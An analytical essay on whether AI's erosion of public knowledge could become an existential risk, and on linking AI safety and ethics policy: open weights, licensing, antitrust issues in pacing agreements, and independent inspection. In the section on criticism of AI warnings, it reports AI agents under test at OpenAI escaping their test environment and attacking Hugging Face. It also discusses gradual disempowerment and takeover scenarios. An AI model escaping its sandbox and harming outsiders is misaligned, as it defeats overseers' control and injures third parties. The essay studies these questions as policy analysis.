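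This research is a good reason to doubt that a flood of AI-written fakes will destroy public debate by itself, as happens in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It is less reassuring about AI answers, because people who read a conspiracy website have usually gone looking for it, while Google shows its summaries by default to people who only want to know about weeds. The fall in contributions is a different kind of problem, because it leaves true information unpublished.

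Societies have recovered from earlier changes in media, though sometimes slowly. Jedlička notes that the printing press helped spread the Reformation and may have contributed to the long wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Printing also made modern science possible, and Europe ended up knowing far more than before, though the transition was hard for people who lived through the wars.

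Past alarms about media have generally been wrong, which is evidence against the accumulative view. The historical record is biased, since nobody would be left to record a correct alarm about extinction, but this matters less for a lasting loss of knowledge or influence, because people would survive to describe it. The comparison is limited, however, because no earlier medium could write its own content or replace the people who worked in other institutions.

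### Does having few suppliers make correction harder?

Relying on a few AI models creates what *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls a single point of failure, where one fault disrupts every organisation that relies on the same system. An expert on food and water security interviewed for the assessment similarly said that farmers become less resilient when they rely too heavily on any one technique. A society with several ways of finding things out can use one to check another.

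More AI companies would provide only some of this protection. Chen found that models from different companies fail on many of the same questions, so newspapers, universities and forums are probably better checks on an assistant than another assistant is. Losing those sources may therefore matter more than the number of AI companies.

Competition matters more for removing a supplier that abuses its position. Grey and Segerie write that the concentration of power in AI will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. ChatGPT's loss of much of its lead doesn't fit this claim well. But Google gained the most, and it also owns the search page and a great deal of computing power. The ease of switching assistants is weak evidence that anyone could displace a company with so many other advantages.

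Having many suppliers also gives little protection if they all answer to the same government. In that case, their independence from the state matters more than their market shares. China's AI companies, for example, compete with one another but must all follow the same rules on political content.

As long as governments are stronger than companies, having few suppliers can make problems easier to correct. Britain's competition authority got publishers new controls by writing rules for one company. Writing and enforcing rules for a hundred companies would have taken far longer. Having so few suppliers would become dangerous if the dominant company became powerful enough to choose its regulators.

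Some people want to keep the most capable models in the hands of a few trusted companies so that criminals can't misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this would concentrate power and leave more of society exposed to the same failures. Restricting the models to prevent one kind of catastrophe could therefore make another kind more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make institutions more resilient.

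### Is there a point of no return?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent human disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way of getting it back. Both conditions could be met while officials still held elections and signed laws, if those officials could no longer understand or change what automated systems did.

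None of the effects on public knowledge measured so far comes close to meeting the second condition. Google could turn off its summaries, legislators could pay for journalism, and programmers could start posting again. In the invented example of accumulated damage, crossing the threshold makes recovery harder but not impossible, since even the society stuck near 100 units could recover if it cut new damage far enough.

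Lost knowledge is usually recoverable too, if somebody notices it has gone. Around 2000, the American government wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads but no longer knew how to make Fogbank, one of the materials in them. It had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Engineers eventually learned to make it again, after a delay and tens of millions of dollars in spending. The government had a powerful reason to persist. A society that never realised what it had lost would have no reason to recover it, but it is hard to see how this could happen with everything that matters at once.

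Permanent political control is the more plausible way to reach a point of no return. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, officials defected, soldiers refused to shoot or foreign armies intervened. Grey and Segerie point out that abolishing slavery and winning women the vote also required people to organise against those in power. AI could weaken several of these checks if rulers used it to identify opponents early and to carry out orders that officials or soldiers might refuse.

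It would not weaken all of them. Governments compete with one another, and Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The loss would be permanent for all humanity only if every major power followed the same course or one came to dominate the rest. Both are possible, but no current measure of AI concentration shows that either has begun.

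### Existential, or only very bad?

Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, from existential risks, which allow none. They class the collapse of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation as catastrophic. By that standard, most harms to public knowledge would be serious but not existential, even if they grew a great deal.

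Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more closely connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The same connections also helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and produce vaccines within a year, and the world economy recovered. The pandemic therefore supports her claim about how fast a shock can travel much better than her claim that the damage would be irreversible. She also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential, and the present evidence fits that version more easily.

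The economist Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), wrote that a loss of human influence may not be bad. The industrial revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people now regret it. An aristocrat could lose power and still live more comfortably than before. The comparison usefully separates losing influence from being worse off. However, the aristocracy lost power to people whose welfare plainly matters. Whether AI systems have any welfare is an open question, and someone who thinks they have none won't see their gain in power as a benefit to anyone. Aristocrats also kept the protection of laws that applied to everyone, and people might lose that protection if no institution needed them.

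The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a loss of control over AI as a possibility on which experts disagree widely. It separately discusses risks to human autonomy, citing early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept its output. It doesn't present these effects as proof that an existential catastrophe is under way. The first edition, published in January 2025, also warned that market concentration could create single points of failure.

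### When several trends move together

Publishers are losing clicks, programmers are asking fewer public questions, Wikipedia is losing editors and AI developers are disclosing less. There is good evidence that AI caused the lost clicks and Stack Overflow's early losses, but not the rest. Wikipedia was losing editors long before ChatGPT, so these trends may not be part of a single decline.

Trends can also seem connected because of how people choose them. Suppose researchers track 20 unrelated measures of public knowledge, each as likely to improve as to worsen. About ten will worsen by chance, and an article that mentions only those ten will appear to describe a single decline. A fair list would also include improvements, such as the falling price of AI models and the growing variety of their answers since 2022.

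Even if AI use and a harm are connected, the causation could run in either direction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Similarly, people might rely on AI answers because they had already stopped trusting newspapers.

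Li and colleagues believe that researchers neglect accumulative harms because they are hard to see, and that this difficulty isn't evidence against them. That is true, but it isn't evidence for them either. A slow harm can look like no harm for several years, so the accumulative view needs predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Predictions that could fail

The accumulative view differs from a list of separate harms because it predicts that harms are worse in combination. Suppose researchers measure how many days different towns take to discover that their drinking water is contaminated. They could fit the equation

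Days = β₀ + β₁N + β₂A + β₃NA + ε

where *N* is 1 if a town has lost its local newspaper, *A* is 1 if most residents rely on AI answers, and ε is everything else. β₁ and β₂ are the delays that each change causes alone. β₃ is the extra delay when both happen, and the accumulative view predicts that it is above zero. If losing the newspaper adds 20 days and relying on AI adds 10, a town with both should take more than 30 days longer. If β₃ were close to zero in many studies of this kind, the harms would be adding up without compounding.

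A comparison of towns with and without newspapers would have to use towns that are alike in other ways, because poor towns may both lose their newspapers and neglect their pipes. Different launch dates can provide better comparisons. AI Overviews reached France more than two years after they reached the United States, so researchers could check whether the same problems appeared in both countries after a similar time from launch.

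Another prediction is that societies should recover more slowly from each new shock. Ecologists look for slower recovery as a warning that a lake or forest is close to a sudden change. A society that repairs 20% of the remaining damage each year needs about three years to repair half of it, while one that repairs 10% needs about six and a half. For public knowledge, researchers could measure how long a false claim keeps appearing in AI answers after fact-checkers have refuted it, and whether that time is growing.

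Such a warning could come too late. In the invented example, repairs slow down only after the damage passes 60 units, so an observer would see nothing unusual beforehand. Kasirzadeh lists early-warning signals as an open research question.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence by AI's share of the economy, how many large corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture they produce, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. These measures show how much people have delegated, but people can delegate without losing influence. A minister who uses an AI adviser, for example, may still overrule it. A better test would be to count how often people try to change an automated decision and succeed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers studying military systems still need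 a formal definition of gradual disempowerment before they can detect it by following those systems over many years.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complicated to use by arguing that its complexity directs attention to interactions that simpler models miss. That helps only if researchers choose their thresholds in advance, and she leaves that choice to later work. Without thresholds, people can dismiss any recovery as temporary and count any new problem as confirmation. A fair test would name the outcomes now. The accumulative view will have failed for public knowledge if, in ten years, the countries that use AI answers most are still correcting public errors as quickly as they do today, have replaced the sources they lost and can still displace a dominant supplier.

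## Should present harms and long-run risks be treated as one problem?

Governments and funders can't wait ten years for that test before deciding whether the same regulators, budgets and campaigns should cover both AI's present harms and its extreme risks. The decision doesn't depend entirely on whether the present harms are an early stage of something worse, because one measure can address two problems even when neither causes the other. Clean water, for example, prevents both cholera and typhoid.

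Researchers mostly work on the two subjects separately. Those who study present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, usually call their field AI ethics, while those who study loss of control and the misuse of very capable systems call theirs AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The split may be less sharp than this suggests, because Roytburg and Miller sorted people by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

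Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to rate how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field's arguments. About 95% hardly engaged with them. Of the remaining 163, only 59 tried to combine the two fields' concerns in a substantial way.

### Why join them?

Some present and future harms have the same cause. A company that hurries to release a model before its rivals do has less time to check the model's answers to voters and to find out whether the model can break into other people's computers.

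Present harms could also make other disasters worse, even if they don't add up to a disaster themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests ways existing AI could affect risks from other sources. For example, a public that no longer trusted health information might respond badly to an engineered pandemic.

Dividing the work by when harms are expected can leave gaps. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up separate questions, such as when a harm will arise and how capable AI must be to cause it. The paper suggests that researchers may have neglected harms that fall between the immediate and the very distant. The loss of contributors to public knowledge could be one of these, since it is already measurable but might take decades to do its full damage.

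A joint campaign might also attract more people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization", while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to engage more with AI policy, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. But the owner of a gardening magazine could well support independent audits of Google without having an opinion about extinction.

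### Objections from both sides

Many people who work on present harms fear that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from those harms. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in Nature made a similar appeal that year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial, arguing that good regulation has to deal with both present harms and long-run risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophic risks.

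AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes a milder position. It accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent governance.

Critics add that such warnings suit AI companies, because a company that says its product could end civilisation is also advertising how powerful the product is. An essay on the website Flux argues that it "requires far less sacrifice" for companies to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with immediate harms. This charge is weaker than it used to be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused some training and slowed other development. These measures must have cost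 the company money.

People who work on extreme risks object to joining the two subjects for a different reason. If "existential" covers lost web traffic, it covers almost any serious social problem, and funders can no longer use the word to set priorities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh quotes Hinton as an example of the separation she wants to end. But even she proposes separate measures, with central controls for a sudden AI takeover and a network of specialised regulators for harms that accumulate.

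### Do warnings about extinction reduce other worries?

If extreme warnings distract the public, people who have just read about AI destroying humanity should worry less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

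In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

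The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on how people rated immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the study tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
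|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result, and its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

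The experiments make a large, immediate effect on people's concern unlikely. They are a weaker test of whether people neglect one danger for another, because participants rated each kind of harm separately and could rate both highly. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for several years.

### Money, laws and news coverage

The most important form of distraction may be institutional. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice and a parliament has only so many days for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the survey result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction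 claim "simply is not true".

Evidence about newspapers is limited. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, finds that articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term ones after ChatGPT appeared. Coverage of extinction evidently didn't push other risks out of the Swedish news, but the study can't show how much attention those risks would have received without it.

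If a donor who cares only about extinction starts funding AI research, work on present harms loses no money directly, though it may lose staff to better-paid jobs. It does lose money if existing funders move their grants to long-run risks. Researchers could look for such shifts by following the same foundations and government agencies over time. They could also check whether bills on present harms stall more often when a parliament takes up extreme risks.

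### Releasing model weights

The two aims conflict most directly over open-weight models. Releasing a model's parameters gives more people control over AI, but nobody can recall the copies if the model proves dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski makes a good case for spreading access to AI. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which could benefit from wider access. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but argues that more researchers should therefore be able to study it, writing that "Safety is error correction." He also objects to letting a few companies decide what others may do. For instance, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen Claude's replies to people who seemed to be using them to train rival models, and reversed it after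 researchers complained.

The best argument on the other side is that a developer can release a model later but can't take it back. An invented example shows what the value of waiting depends on. Suppose a release is worth 100 units a year to the public, so a six-month delay costs 50. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model would enable a disaster costing 10,000 units, and that six months of testing would reveal 60% of such dangers in time. The delay then prevents an average loss of

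0.01 × 10,000 × 0.6 = 60 units

which is slightly more than it costs. If testing revealed only 40% of such dangers, the delay would cost more than it prevented. The case for waiting therefore requires good tests as well as a frightening scenario.

Delaying the open release of a model by some months would do little harm to public knowledge, since everyday questions rarely need the newest model. The conflict between safety and public access becomes serious if some models are never safe to release openly, because the gap between open and closed models could then keep growing.

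Konwinski instead proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work with the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. This could spread expertise without releasing every model, but he proposes no rule for deciding which models the commons should publish.

### Licences and costly safety duties

A government could require a licence or extensive safety testing before a company releases a powerful model. Like fees for publishers' content, these requirements would burden small firms most. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes this objection to the regulation that Anthropic's chief executive wants. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and few newcomers could afford that.

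The argument for such duties is that a dangerous model does as much harm whether a large or a small company made it. Rules can still take account of company size by applying only to models above a certain level of capability. Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter rules for small companies that aren't building frontier models, according to Lawfare, a legal website.

That would protect a company that builds a specialised gardening assistant, but not one that wants to challenge OpenAI or Google, because the challenger would have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for the tests, perhaps from a levy on the largest developers' revenue.

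### When rivals agree to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers. The table gives invented profits for one of two developers.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
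| This developer tests first | 5 | 1 |
| This developer releases at once | 6 | 3 |

Each company earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does, so both release at once and earn 3. If they agreed to test first, each would earn 5. Companies that fix prices have the same kind of incentive, since they all earn more by agreeing not to undercut each other, which each would otherwise do. The companies' wish to cooperate therefore doesn't show whether the public would benefit.

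Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that no such agreement is necessary, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. But Hugging Face was harmed by a model OpenAI was still testing, and customers may never hear about harm to outsiders, so they can't easily punish a company for it.

American law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the request for an exemption from antitrust law a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing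 of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

Four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the alleged agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging it privately. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the subscribers don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation.

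Cooperation on safety can also limit how safe products become. European car makers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, which cost them about $1 billion in fines. Developers could similarly agree on a low standard of testing and stop competing to exceed it. *The “Safety” Cartel* describes another danger: a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model may reach the market.

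Having few leading developers makes an agreement easier to reach but also easier to abuse. A public authority could reduce that risk by setting the minimum tests itself, publishing them and leaving every company free to do more. It could also set an end date for any temporary delay, so that the delay doesn't protect the leading companies indefinitely.

### Measures that serve both aims

Independent inspection would help with both present and extreme harms. Amodei wants groups such as METR, which tests advanced models, to have access to developers' systems similar to that of employees. Inspectors with that access could look for dangerous capabilities and check whether anyone had changed an assistant's instructions to favour its owner. These tasks would need different specialists, since a person who can recognise a model's attempt to escape a test environment may know nothing about voter registration.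 Inspectors would also need funding that doesn't depend on the company they inspect.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have so far done little of this work together. Among the 59 papers that tried to combine the two fields' concerns, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. These numbers are small, and AI ethics researchers have written a great deal about audits elsewhere, so they don't seem to lack interest in public oversight.

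A shared system for reporting incidents would also be useful. Developers could report a wrong election deadline and an escaped agent to the same authority, which would publish most reports but withhold details that might help an attacker.

Tests could also cover several companies' systems at once, since models share many errors and an attack that works on one system may work on others built from the same parts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on failures involving many systems that connected the two fields, so this is a neglected subject for joint research.

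Some measures, such as paying for local journalism or securing data centres against the theft of dangerous models, each help with only one of the two problems. A regulator could use the same inspectors and incident reports for both but guarantee each its own budget, so that a frightening event at a laboratory wouldn't take money away from checking what assistants tell voters.
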